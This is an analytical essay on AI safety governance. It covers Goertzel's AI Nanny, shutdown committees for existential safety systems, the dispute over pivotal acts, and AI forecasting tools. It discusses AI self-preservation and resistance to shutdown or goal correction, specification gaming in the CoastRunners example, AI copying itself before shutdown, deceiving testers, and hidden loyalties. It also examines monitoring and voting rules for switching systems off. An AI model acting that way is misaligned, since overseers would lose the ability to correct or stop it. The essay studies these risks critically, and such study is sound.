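The goal about majority opinion would stop the Nanny from doing things most people would hate. It doesn't protect minorities, and it depends on the Nanny's predictions of how people would react to plans they have never heard of. Goertzel's robots include teachers, so the Nanny could also influence the opinions that are supposed to restrain it.

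### Five premises and a missing one

Goertzel rests his case on five premises:

1. Nobody can practicably halt the exponential advance of technology.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. People will become less and less able to monitor technology around the world and forestall disasters.
4. Building an AI Nanny is significantly easier than building a technology that would very probably launch a good Singularity.
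5. A permanent or very long constraint on new technology is undesirable.

He calls the fifth a value judgement and the others likely but uncertain. He concludes from these that trying to build an AI Nanny is probably a good idea.

History gives the first premise some support. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, found no precedent for giving up a general-purpose technology permanently. China renounced seafaring in the 1400s and Japan gave up firearms in the 1600s, but China now has a navy and Japan fought in the Second World War. Western countries abandoned the pesticide DDT, but it had reasonable alternatives, and AGI probably has none. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues instead that superhuman AGI is far from inevitable. It proposes hard limits on the computing power used to train and run AI, which governments could enforce because only a handful of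 companies make the specialised chips, but it admits that the political will is missing.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Halting technology in general may be impossible, but the case for a Nanny depends on the stronger claim that people can't hold back even the few most dangerous lines of research. Goertzel believes this, and doubts that selective bans can last, because they will become harder to enforce as destruction becomes easier. That reply depends on his second premise, and Robin Hanson had seen no data showing that small groups were becoming steadily more destructive.

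The third premise, if true, is a reason to build AI that helps people monitor technology, but it does not show that the AI should also govern. In the fourth, Goertzel compares the Nanny only with something he says nobody has any idea how to build, so the Nanny could be much easier to build and still be too hard. According to the Alignment Forum's *Nanny AI* entry, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon dispute even this comparison, arguing that a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in programming a friendly superintelligence. The fifth premise is awkward for Goertzel because 200 years is already a very long constraint, and he suggests launching the Nanny again if nobody has found a solution by then.

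Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. None of them says how likely the Nanny is to cause a catastrophe itself. Let *f* be the chance that it does, *r* the chance of an existential catastrophe despite a Nanny that works as intended, and *q* the chance over the same period under the best alternative policy. Building a Nanny reduces the risk only if

f + (1 − f)r < q

Toby Ord's estimate of one in six per century would give *q* = 1 − (5/6)², or about 31% over two centuries, if the risk stayed constant and nobody did anything new about it. A Nanny that removed every other danger would then reduce the total risk only if its own chance of going permanently wrong were below 31%. If vaccines, treaties and limits on computing power halved the risk in each century, the threshold would fall to about 16%. Ord's figure is rough, and nobody has a way to estimate *f*.

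Goertzel accepts that the test is whether the Nanny is better than the alternatives. But most of the alternatives he discusses are grand: giving up technology, building a friendly superintelligence straight away, or accepting that machines will replace humanity. He does not consider whether protective technologies and ordinary agreements might reduce the risk enough that nobody needs to gamble on building a Nanny.

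### Goertzel's answers to his critics

Goertzel spends much of the essay replying to complaints he had heard about the idea. One is that a Nanny would require a world government, and he more or less agrees. Either one party would install the Nanny without asking anyone else, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they do now. He finds both conceivable. If one party acted alone, other nuclear powers would have good reason to treat it as conquest.

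Cooperation would not be easy even if everyone had reason to think the machine was safe. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which an American company solves the key technical problems of AI safety in the 2030s and has a superhuman AI monitor AI development worldwide. The system invents far better methods than people had, but putting them into practice still takes substantial trust, political support and time. Governments that trusted one another enough to install a Nanny might also be able to agree on many of the restrictions it would enforce, and would then need it less.

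Another objection is that the builders might hide an override that made the Nanny obey only them. Goertzel replies that anyone who suspected this would probably capture the builders and torture them for the password, which gives them a reason not to create one. This is a poor safeguard because it deters only builders who expect to be suspected and cannot protect themselves. If the torture worked, the torturers would also gain control of the world. His other answer, that an open, international and democratic project would make a hidden override less likely, is much better. It still requires outside inspectors who could detect a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden tendency of the system to serve one person or group.

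Critics also ask why the Nanny would keep its goals instead of becoming a dictator. Goertzel answers that power corrupts people because of human psychology, and that engineers who build a system to pursue certain goals have no reason to expect it to adopt selfish ones instead. This is a fair reply to people who assume that a powerful machine must turn greedy.

Goertzel's reply to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro is less convincing. Omohundro argued that AI systems would tend to acquire resources and protect themselves whatever their goals. Goertzel calls the argument mainly evolutionary and says that it applies to systems competing with others of similar power, whereas the Nanny would have no such competitors. But Sotala and Yampolskiy present it as an argument from economic theory. Extra resources and continued existence help with nearly any goal, whether or not there are rivals. A Nanny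 with a duty to abolish disease could not do so while switched off, so perfect loyalty to its goals would give it a reason to prevent a shutdown.

In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) considered it unlikely that any method could guarantee that advanced AGI would be friendly to humans. This is compatible with Goertzel's confidence that the Nanny's goals would be stable, because a system's goals can be stable without being friendly.

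That adds weight to the next complaint, that nobody can specify the goals precisely and the Nanny would not let anyone adjust them later. Goertzel calls this a tough problem without a perfect solution. He relies on the Nanny's duty to keep an open mind, but admits that it might misinterpret that duty too, and he recommends getting a feel for the system before giving it much power. He answers only "Oops" to the last question, which asks what would happen if people noticed a fatal flaw shortly after the launch and could not undo their mistake.

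### Capture and correction

The Nanny does not accept changes to its goals, which creates this problem but also protects it from theft. Suppose that ten years after the launch a general demands that it treat his political opponents as a threat to humanity. The Nanny rejects the demand. A year later its designers discover that it has been counting all research on ageing as dangerous, and they ask it to accept a corrected list of goals. It rejects that request too. Both are requests to change its goals, and nothing in the change itself shows which request is legitimate.

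The designers could add a test for accepting changes to the goals, such as a secret key, a referendum or a court's approval. Anyone who stole the key, rigged the vote or packed the court could then change the goals. Each test that makes correction easier also gives a usurper a way to try to seize control, but without any test the original goals can never be changed.

The duty to keep an open mind helps only when the Nanny has misread its designers. If they meant "dangerous research" to exclude work on ageing, they could try to persuade the Nanny of its error, but there would be no misreading to correct if they had included such work deliberately and later regretted it. The Nanny would also have to decide who counts as thoughtful, and it might find a clever impostor more persuasive than an honest engineer.

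A second machine could watch the first, and Goertzel has elsewhere proposed a community of AGIs of roughly equal intelligence that police one another. Sotala and Yampolskiy think this might catch a single system that went wrong. But it would not help if most of the systems shared the same flaw, and they might unite against people instead of against the misbehaving one.

### A narrower Nanny

Turchin's narrow AI Nanny keeps the worldwide surveillance but gives up general intelligence. A global "AI police" would use programs that each do a limited task well, such as finding hidden connections in large databases, to look for unauthorised work on superintelligence and for other catastrophic threats. The system's power would come more from its data and the state behind it than from its own intelligence, so its operators should find it easier to understand and switch off.

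The drawback is that people would hold all the power that Goertzel gives to the machine. Turchin thinks the most likely builder is the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower, which would use a temporary lead in narrow AI to dominate other states and then police them. He calls this dangerous but realistic and does not recommend it. A state that overestimated its lead could start a world war. One that succeeded might become totalitarian or corrupt, and its original aim would probably have been nationalist rather than to protect humanity. A narrow system might also fail to foresee new dangers, which would push its owners towards building the more intelligent kind.

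Turchin's other variant would use an "upload", a computer copy of a human mind, because it would differ less from people than an artificial mind would. But power is known to corrupt human minds. Sotala and Yampolskiy make the related point that a team of uploaded researchers running at high speed could wield tremendous power and would need to be extremely trustworthy.

### Existential safety systems and the off switch

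Critch and Krueger's existential safety systems are still more modest. They need not use AI, and Critch and Krueger suggest that some existing government agencies might qualify. The Nanny would detect threats, judge them and act on its judgement, whereas most of Critch and Krueger's examples have a single task, such as forecasting hazardous technologies so that human authorities can prepare for them. Officials can ignore a bad forecast, but they can also ignore a good one, so how well such a system protects people depends on how governments respond to its warnings.

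Sharing control of one system might also reduce the incentive to race. Critch and Krueger argue that states or companies would feel less pressure to get ahead by building their own systems if they could each feed their beliefs and values into a shared one. This is an advantage over any plan that puts one superpower in charge, but it raises the question of who may turn the shared system off.

Critch and Krueger's rule lets any committee member start a shutdown, so a hostile government could disable the system by capturing just one member through bribery or threats. If every member had to agree, one captured member could keep a dangerous system running. Under an intermediate rule that requires *k* of *n* members to agree, someone who wants to stop a sound system needs to capture *k* members, and someone who wants to keep a faulty one running needs to capture *n* − *k* + 1.

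| Votes needed for a shutdown, out of nine | Captured members needed to disable a sound system | Captured members needed to keep a faulty system running |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 |

The two numbers in a row always add up to *n* + 1, so changing the rule to make one abuse harder makes the other easier. Both become harder only if the committee grows. A majority rule still has a large advantage over the extremes. Suppose an enemy has a 10% chance of capturing each of nine members, independently. The enemy then has a 61% chance of capturing at least one member, but only about a 0.09% chance of capturing at least five. In practice, a government that can threaten one member can often threaten several, so the advantage would be smaller. A majority rule is also slower, because five people take longer to decide than one.

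The best rule therefore depends on which mistake would do more harm. Letting any member stop the system makes sense if it only issues warnings, since a wrongful shutdown would mean a few days without forecasts. But the Nanny would run hospitals, factories and traffic, so stopping it suddenly might kill many people. Critch and Krueger point out that one doctor can safely take a day off sick, but it would be dangerous for every doctor in a hospital to do so at once. A partial shutdown can be even worse. For example, pilots can normally take off safely, but doing so would be extremely dangerous if every air traffic controller had stopped work. An AI system might also have copied its code to another machine before the shutdown.

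A vote is useful only if the members dare to call one. A member with suspicions about the system might keep quiet, because if the proposal failed and the system found out, it might make a later shutdown harder. Critch and Krueger therefore want the committee to be able to meet where the system cannot observe it. They recommend physical and computer security first and, as a further safeguard, designing the system to ignore the committee's private discussions even if it learns of them. But they warn that if the system never acts on leaked information, nobody may notice the leak, and a malfunction could later remove the restraint. Private meetings seem hard to arrange with a Nanny connected to surveillance systems everywhere.

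### Following the letter of a goal

Goertzel's confidence about stable goals rested on theory in 2011. Since then, trained AI systems have often met a goal as written while defeating its purpose, which researchers call specification gaming. In 2016 OpenAI described a system it had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI had assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. Instead, the system found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat kept catching fire and ramming other boats, but it scored about 20% more on average than human players.

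The system still pursued the score it had been given, rather than a selfish goal, but by means its designers never intended. So the example does not refute Goertzel's answer about goal drift, but it undermines his hope that imprecise goals would be manageable.

His fourth premise also looks weaker than it did in 2011. Goertzel expected the first advanced AGI to have explicit goals and an architecture its designers understood, like his own OpenCog project. He conceded that turning an AGI into a Nanny might be harder if its designers didn't understand its inner workings well. He was thinking of systems that closely imitate the brain, but the description also fits the large trained neural networks behind today's leading AI systems quite well.

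A purpose-built guardian might behave better. Its builders could spend decades on it, give it a different architecture and reject any version that exceeded its authority. The CoastRunners system was a research model playing a game, and nobody had tried to make it safe enough to govern anything, so its failure doesn't show how often a Nanny would fail. But nobody has built a guardian that stays within its limits, and *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) assigned to monitor other agents are susceptible to the same risks as those they monitor. If people come to rely on the monitors, a failure could have broad and lasting effects.

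The standard would also have to be far higher than for a commercial product. If a Nanny had a 1% chance each year of seriously exceeding its authority, independently of other years, it would have only a 13% chance of getting through 200 years without doing so. Raising that chance to 99% would require a yearly risk of about one in 20,000. Tests before the launch could hardly establish a figure that low, because testers cannot observe how a system with limited powers in a laboratory would behave if it controlled the world. OpenAI found the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra while it could still withhold the model, but after a Nanny's launch, its builders would no longer be the ones to decide whether to withdraw it.

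## One decisive intervention or many: the dispute over pivotal acts

Goertzel's AI Nanny would guard the world for up to two centuries. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which now works on the dangers of advanced AI, has discussed a much shorter intervention. People would use a powerful AI for one very large task, which he calls a *pivotal act*, to end the immediate danger. AI safety researchers have argued since 2022 about whether anyone should plan a pivotal act.

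### What counts as pivotal

*Pivotal act*, Yudkowsky's entry in the online encyclopaedia Arbital, defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. By late 2021 researchers were using the term for good events that "upset the current gameboard", either by securing a good outcome or by drastically raising the chance of one. Raising that chance from 10% to 90% would qualify, while raising it from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but not pivotal.

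Yudkowsky defined the term this strictly because he expected people to stretch it. A researcher who wanted a safety grant might propose a paper on how self-driving lorries affect employment, and argue that unemployment slows growth, which worsens relations between countries, which makes an AI arms race harder to prevent. Even curing cancer isn't pivotal in this sense, since dangerous AI would still be coming.

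The definition does not require force. In one of the entry's examples, a limited AI copies the minds of fifty researchers into computers and runs them 10,000 times faster than normal. In a single week, each could do about 190 years of work on AI safety. Other candidates include making people far more intelligent than anyone alive, and preventing hostile superintelligences from arising anywhere. A united world government with a powerful system for monitoring dangerous technologies is only a borderline case.

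### Why one safe project is not enough

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky argues that somebody must carry out a pivotal act. He supposes that two years after the leading project becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If the strongest projects all held back, weaker ones would eventually catch up unless progress in both chips and software stopped worldwide. So a company does not remove the danger by building only a weak, harmless AI, or by building a powerful one safely and leaving its rivals alone. He concludes that while only a few projects have AGI, they must use it to stop anyone else from building an unsafe one.

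Suppose six projects each have an independent 20% chance of causing extinction. The chance that at least one does so is 74%. If one project becomes perfectly safe and the others don't change, that chance falls only to 67%.

He also argues that no AI could be weak enough to be harmless and still strong enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. If a weak system were enough, he sees no reason why people couldn't do the job already. In his view, the AI would have to be capable of killing everyone, and its builders would have to design it so that it didn't. He compares it to a nuclear core, which is safe only as long as engineers maintain the properties that stop it melting down. The AI's builders would have to get this right on their first attempt at a dangerous system.

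Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs", the graphics processors on which companies train and run AI. In one version, microscopic machines copy themselves, spread through the open air and melt the chips. He says he doesn't advocate this, partly because an AI that had to find every chip in a complicated world would be needlessly hard to control. All the pivotal acts he knows of are politically unacceptable, and he expects them to remain so. He therefore uses burning GPUs, as a mild overestimate, to discuss how much power such acts require without proposing any of them.

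He later added that he had chosen the phrase to be frank about how frightening such acts are. One reader asked whether anybody had ever been reassured to hear that he had something else, equally extreme, in mind. Because the phrase stands in for an operation he hasn't described, critics can ask whether an AI that powerful would be controllable, but they can't check whether the operation would work or how many people would die in it.

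### Critch's case against planning one

Andrew Critch, who co-wrote the work on existential safety systems, objected in 2022 to one kind of pivotal act, in which an AGI company forcibly shuts down all the others. The company might hack into their computers and destroy their data, send tiny robots to wreck their hardware, flood the media with campaigns to have them closed, or threaten them. Critch argued that merely intending to do this would cause harm long before the company had an AGI.

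The first difficulty is staffing, because the company would need people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary, and other institutions would not want to work with them. As the company grew, newcomers who doubted the plan might look like potential traitors, so colleagues would come to distrust one another. The chief executive would also have to wonder whether an employee willing to sabotage other companies for the greater good might one day sabotage this one. Once the company had a powerful system, its staff would feel pressure to use it before competitors could stop them or prepare a defence.

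Rivals would hear about the plan, if only from people who changed jobs. They would have reason to fear for their property and even their lives, since an attack on hardware could go wrong. A company that expects an attack from whoever finishes first has a strong incentive to finish first and to spend less time on safety. A plan meant to end the race would therefore make it more dangerous.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that governments would be frightened too, because a laboratory strong enough to take away everyone's powerful computers could also dictate a new world order. He thinks states would correctly see the laboratory as a threat to their existence, and that Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how forcefully they would respond. A state that learned of the plan might seize the laboratory.

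Critch also finds a gap in the reasoning. He accepts that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if other projects carry on, one of them will probably build an unsafe system. But he argues that it does not follow that the first company to build a safe AGI should attack the rest, because the world, rather than that company, would be allowing them to continue. Before it has AGI, the company will probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who had not believed in them. Those outsiders could then help to bring in regulation.

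He thinks humanity should develop ways to disable hardware by force in an emergency, such as devices that emit a non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse, in case an AI escapes onto the internet or a reckless country builds AGI unsafely. But he objects to AGI companies planning to build and use such weapons themselves.

### Reaching the outcome through many institutions

Critch proposes pursuing the same goal without relying on a single actor. He uses *pivotal outcome* for a change large enough to put humanity on a safer path, and *pivotal process* for a series of steps by many institutions that leads to such a change. His example is an "AI immune system". The internet, including satellites and household devices, would become much more secure, and a network of pulse emitters would shut down any equipment that appeared to be running a rogue AI.

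If one company imposed all this on the world, that would be a pivotal act. In a pivotal process, one firm might design the emitters, several states might install them under their own laws, and others might improve the security of their networks. Critch thinks a process would be safer because the world would change piece by piece, and easier because nobody would seem to be preparing a takeover. He admits it would require solving many coordination problems, and he doesn't predict success.

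Christiano goes further and calls the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided. He argues that safe AI systems could reduce the danger by advancing alignment research, by demonstrating the risks convincingly, and by using up opportunities that an unsafe AI might otherwise exploit to grow rapidly. None of these would need to be decisive on its own. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a later assessment of Yudkowsky's list, agrees that talk of burning chips makes people overestimate how powerful an AI must be to help. An AI could help to persuade legislators, for example, without being able to defeat an army.

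### What the defenders reply

Several defenders of the concept of a pivotal act think that Critch ties it too closely to violence. They point out that running copies of careful researchers at high speed would destroy nobody's property, and that the copies might monitor AI projects closely enough to stop a dangerous one without wrecking the others. One defender welcomed pivotal processes as an extra option but objected to making pivotal acts shameful to discuss. Even someone who thinks humanity has only a 10% chance of needing a pivotal act should want people to examine the possibilities beforehand.

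This is a good argument for open discussion, but it doesn't answer Critch's main complaint, which is about what companies intend rather than what scholars discuss. The peaceful example is also not entirely peaceful, because the copied researchers would still need some power over other people's projects if they found one that was about to kill everybody.

Another reply is that the company's original intentions hardly matter, because an AGI aligned with human interests will talk the company out of a bad pivotal act, or into a good one. But the harms Critch describes would begin years earlier, before staff or rivals could know what the AGI would advise.

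Critics of the term "pivotal act" complain that it encourages people to look for heroic deeds, which are seldom how engineers make complicated systems safe. Armed police could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting the reactor down properly, but nuclear plants get most of their safety from layers of ordinary precautions that stop one failure leading to another. Defenders answer that a general rule cannot settle a particular case, since AGI could be an exception to it. They are right about that, but they still have to show that AGI is an exception. Its novelty alone is not enough, because a new kind of machine could need either a new kind of rescue or a great many precautions.

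Yudkowsky's reply to Critch is the most awkward one for the multilateral side. He asked who would run the pulse emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. A plan can sound gentler because its author has left out these details. Critch's immune system, described in full, might include the universal surveillance of Bostrom's panopticon and a global force able to switch off any data centre. Dividing the work among many states makes it harder for one of them to abuse the system, but a country that never agreed to it is coerced just as much.

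### Whether it would work, and for how long

A pivotal act also has to succeed everywhere at nearly the same moment, because any AI projects that survive will know what has happened. An engineer who commented on Critch's argument compared the task with Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Its makers, widely believed to be two states, knew exactly which equipment they were attacking, but it destroyed only perhaps a tenth of the centrifuges. An attack on all AI projects would have to reach machines with no internet connection, run on many kinds of software, and physically ruin the chips, and it would still miss spare chips in storage.

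Tiny robots could find spare chips, but someone would have to build them first. The engineer estimated that in his own projects, thinking of a solution had taken less than 1% of the effort and making it work had taken the rest. Even standard electronic components could take three months to arrive, or over a year during a shortage. An AGI might design the robots in an afternoon, but it would still need factories, suppliers and test runs, which would be hard to hide. A superintelligence might find a much quicker method, but a company could hardly know that when it adopted the plan, and in the meantime it would be accepting the drawbacks Critch described.

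Even a successful act might gain little time, because stopping rival projects does not remove pressure from within the group in control. Suppose the UN Security Council authorises an AI that permanently blocks all other AI projects. The world must still decide what goals to give the far more powerful system that comes next, and Council members who expect to lose influence may insist on deciding soon. One proposed set of goals might contain a flaw nobody has noticed, such as a way of adding up people's preferences that would lead humanity to die out contentedly over a few dozen generations. The AI that blocked the other projects would not necessarily help anyone find the flaw.

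Under the Arbital entry's definition, an act can be pivotal if it drastically improves the odds, though some defenders say that it must also buy ample time. Under either definition, the value of a delay depends on the plan for using it. A six-year delay would be enough if people had a reliable method that took six years, but otherwise it would only postpone the problem.

### Time, agreement and authority

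Much of the disagreement is about how suddenly the danger will arrive. One defender of pivotal acts expects that once somebody works out how to build AGI, an AGI will destroy the world within a few years unless something stops it, and that the most careful developers will already be behind. On that view, the delay from each extra committee could be fatal. Christiano expects AI to become useful for safety research well before it becomes catastrophically dangerous, which would leave time for many smaller measures. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* judges that the past four years have supported his view, because progress has been fast but gradual. This is some evidence against the need for a single pivotal act. But gradual progress can still end in sudden danger if a system passes every test until it becomes just capable enough to deceive its testers.

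The second uncertainty is whether states can agree. Yudkowsky told Critch to try getting governments to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous, because he thought that should be vastly easier than shutting down AI. Christiano agrees that such coordination has often failed even when the stakes were clearer and the temptation to cheat was weaker, but he gives it a better chance of success than Yudkowsky gives humanity of surviving. Conditions for agreement have worsened in some ways. Chatham House, the British foreign affairs institute, observes that American withdrawals from bodies such as the World Health Organization have undermined international institutions, while China has been strengthening its own parallel ones.

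Training the most advanced AI now takes far more resources than in 2022 and depends on the work of hundreds of thousands of people. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* concludes that governments could prevent such training for more than two years if they were serious. Yudkowsky now also wants states to act, so the two camps are closer in practice than their slogans suggest. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), he called for states to shut down all large AI computing clusters, with no exemption for their own militaries. MIRI's *Summary* outlines a draft agreement against the premature creation of superintelligence, which its governance team published in November 2025. MIRI argues that such an agreement could work without every country if its members controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing.

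More time or a better treaty would not settle who may act for everyone. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that he would accept an AGI that performed a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. This makes sense to someone who thinks extinction is otherwise almost certain, but it would be a terrible gamble to someone who puts the risk at 5%. The people who might die would have had no vote on which estimate to use.

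Sincere laboratories could also be mistaken. If each of six laboratories had a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it had to act, and they decided independently, the chance that at least one would make that mistake would be 47%. A rule that lets anyone save the world by force therefore leaves the decision to whoever is most alarmed or most confident. Requiring several states to agree would reduce that danger, but it would also cause delay and give reluctant states a veto.

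A coalition of states has a better claim to use force than a company, especially if it announces its rules in advance and applies them to its own members. Its claim to use force against countries outside the agreement is weaker. Under Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal, members would destroy a data centre in such a country if necessary, and accept the risk of war. The people living near that data centre would not have consented to the attack, any more than if a private laboratory had carried it out.

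## AI as forecaster, adviser and negotiator

An AI system that only gives advice coerces nobody, and a government can ignore it. In 2025 Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, proposed that people working on existential risk put much more effort into such systems, to help people foresee dangers and agree on what to do. Of these uses, forecasting has the most evidence behind it, and AI now forecasts about as well as the best people. But the evidence comes mostly from questions that resolve within weeks or months. An AI adviser with a good record on such questions could gain a lot of influence over kinds of decisions that nobody has tested it on.

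### Building the useful tools first

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's epistemic tools help people work out what is true and what is coming. They include forecasting systems, automated fact-checkers and AI for philosophy, which might stop a society from unknowingly making a catastrophic moral mistake. Their coordination tools include negotiation software and AI arms inspectors. Their risk-targeted tools each address one danger, for example by automating AI safety research or protecting powerful models from theft.

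Businesses will build many of these tools without encouragement. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that outside effort might speed up the most profitable ones by only a few weeks or months, though it might speed up those with less commercial appeal by years. Even a few months could matter when technology is moving fast. Suppose a remedy is equally likely to arrive at any time from twelve months before the danger to twelve months after it. Bringing the remedy forward by three months then has a 3/24 chance, or 12.5%, of making it arrive before the danger instead of after. If technology moved more slowly and the range were ten years either way, the chance would be only 1.25%.

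People could gain the time by collecting examples of bad decisions to train an adviser on, writing tests that measure how well a program negotiates, or persuading AI companies to reserve computing power for safety research. Officials also have to be willing to use the result, so a good interface or a trusted name may matter as much as a better model. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think that perhaps 30% of people in the existential risk field should already be doing this work, and that the share could reasonably exceed half by the time the tools are important. They give no calculation for either figure. Their main reasons are that few people have explored the area and that someone who directs AI well can get far more done than they could alone.

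Speeding up any use of AI could speed up AI in general, along with its dangers. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that negotiation software is peripheral to AI progress, but concedes that automated research could spill over into other areas and that this would be a drawback. Companies might also have built the same tool anyway, or newer models might make it obsolete, as they did with an earlier generation of translation software. Forethought answers that the market could take a year or two to catch up, and that having the tool during that period might be especially important.

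Forecasting gives some idea of how long a lead lasts. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, found that the five best purpose-built programs in an autumn 2025 tournament beat the plain models they were built on by about as much as plain models improve in nine months. That lead is worth having, but somebody has to keep renewing it, which may not take many people. One man spent less than 150 hours building the program that won the Metaculus Cup, a contest for human and AI forecasters, in September 2026.

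### Sketches of an adviser and a go-between

Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes a forecasting tool as easy to use as a search engine. A health minister might ask it whether an outbreak abroad will become serious. The tool would turn this into precise questions, such as whether three more countries will confirm cases by the end of the month. It would then look for comparable outbreaks, search the news and return a probability for each question. It would also explain how the precise questions differ from what the minister wanted to know. Another tool would run hundreds of simulated futures, in which AI plays the governments and companies and a "game master" program judges what happens when they act. Forethought also wants cheap analysis of public information, so that anyone could see what incentives might lie behind an official statement.

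The authors think such tools would do good overall, but they call this a judgement worth revisiting. People might trust the forecasts too much. Schemers could use them to plan how to gain by harming others. And if more computing power always gives better foresight, the rich could use it to outmanoeuvre the poor. In an early sign of this, one founder of a forecasting company says in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that hedge funds are normally the quickest buyers.

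Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) adds tools for reaching agreement, including AI negotiators. Each party would tell its own AI delegate what it wants. The delegates would negotiate through a neutral mediating system, which could receive confidential information from each side without disclosing it to the other, and return with a proposal. Two governments could learn that a deal is possible without either revealing how much it would have conceded.

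The same secrecy would help companies fix prices or officers plan a coup. Forethought warned in 2025 that coordination tools could help small cliques gain and keep power, and considered tools for making binding commitments especially risky. A state that could irrevocably commit to retaliating could use that threat to extort concessions. Its rivals would want to commit first, perhaps before anyone had thought carefully about the terms.

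### How well AI forecasts

Researchers usually measure a forecaster's accuracy with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is

(p − o)²

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a ceasefire will last until June. If it lasts, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and if it collapses, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The score rewards honesty, because a forecaster who believes the chance is 80% can expect the lowest score by saying 80%.

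The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with a record of exceptionally accurate forecasts. In October 2025 the superforecasters scored 0.081 and GPT-4.5 scored 0.101, where lower is better. Someone who gave the right answer a 72% chance every time would score about 0.08, and someone who gave it 68% would score about 0.10, so the gap was already modest.

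By July 2026 the gap between AI systems and superforecasters had nearly closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, as were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. For Cassi's system the *p*-value was 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. This is consistent with equal accuracy but doesn't prove it. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, which often call for judgement about one-off events.

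Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. The human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although discussion and revision are normally essential to their method. An earlier test also found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, so it was more or less copying them. Good Judgment complains that nobody has checked whether the newest systems do the same. The company sells human forecasts and has an interest in the answer, but the Institute concedes that its human baseline becomes less reliable with age, and it planned a new round for autumn 2026.

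Metaculus avoids the stale baseline by giving its professional forecasters and the AI programs the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares the performance of a team of the best programs with that of a team of professionals.

| Round | AI team's score against the professionals (0 is a tie) | Was the professionals' lead statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
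| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × ln(a/p), where a is the probability the AI team gave to the actual outcome and p is the probability the professionals gave it. If the professionals gave the actual outcome 70%, a score of −20 means the AI team would typically have given it 57%, and a score of −0.26 means 69.8%. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI might pass the professionals by mid-2027. The near-tie came earlier than that, though the projection was about simpler systems. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual program in the summer round.

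On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and that the cup covers only the next four months. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a human forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, calls such contests "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". Together, the results and these caveats suggest that the best AI systems forecast short-term questions about as well as the best people. A human superforecast can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

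AI forecasters will also answer long-term questions. For *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander asked one system how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. It started three subsidiary AI agents, read websites on vaccines and air cleaning, and answered 7% after five minutes. The reasoning was sensible, but nobody can score the answer until 2040.

### Why the record may not carry over to extinction

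Forecasts of extinction are even harder to evaluate. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of human extinction next year at 1% and another puts it at 0.01%. Their forecasts can be scored only if humanity survives, and their Brier scores for that question would then be 0.0001 and 0.00000001, a difference too small to notice in the average of a few hundred ordinary questions.

Waiting for more evidence takes a very long time. If the risk were a constant 1% a year, the chance of surviving *n* years would be 0.99ⁿ. To rule out that risk at the usual 95% confidence level, observers would need this chance to fall to 5% or less:

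n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298

So it would take about 300 event-free years to show that the first adviser was too pessimistic. Toby Ord's estimate of one in six per century is about 0.18% a year, and ruling that out would take about 1,640 years. Even then, the record would be weaker evidence than it seems, because the risk from engineered pathogens was not the same in 1726 as it is now, and because anyone alive to check the record will find no human extinction in it, whatever the risk was.

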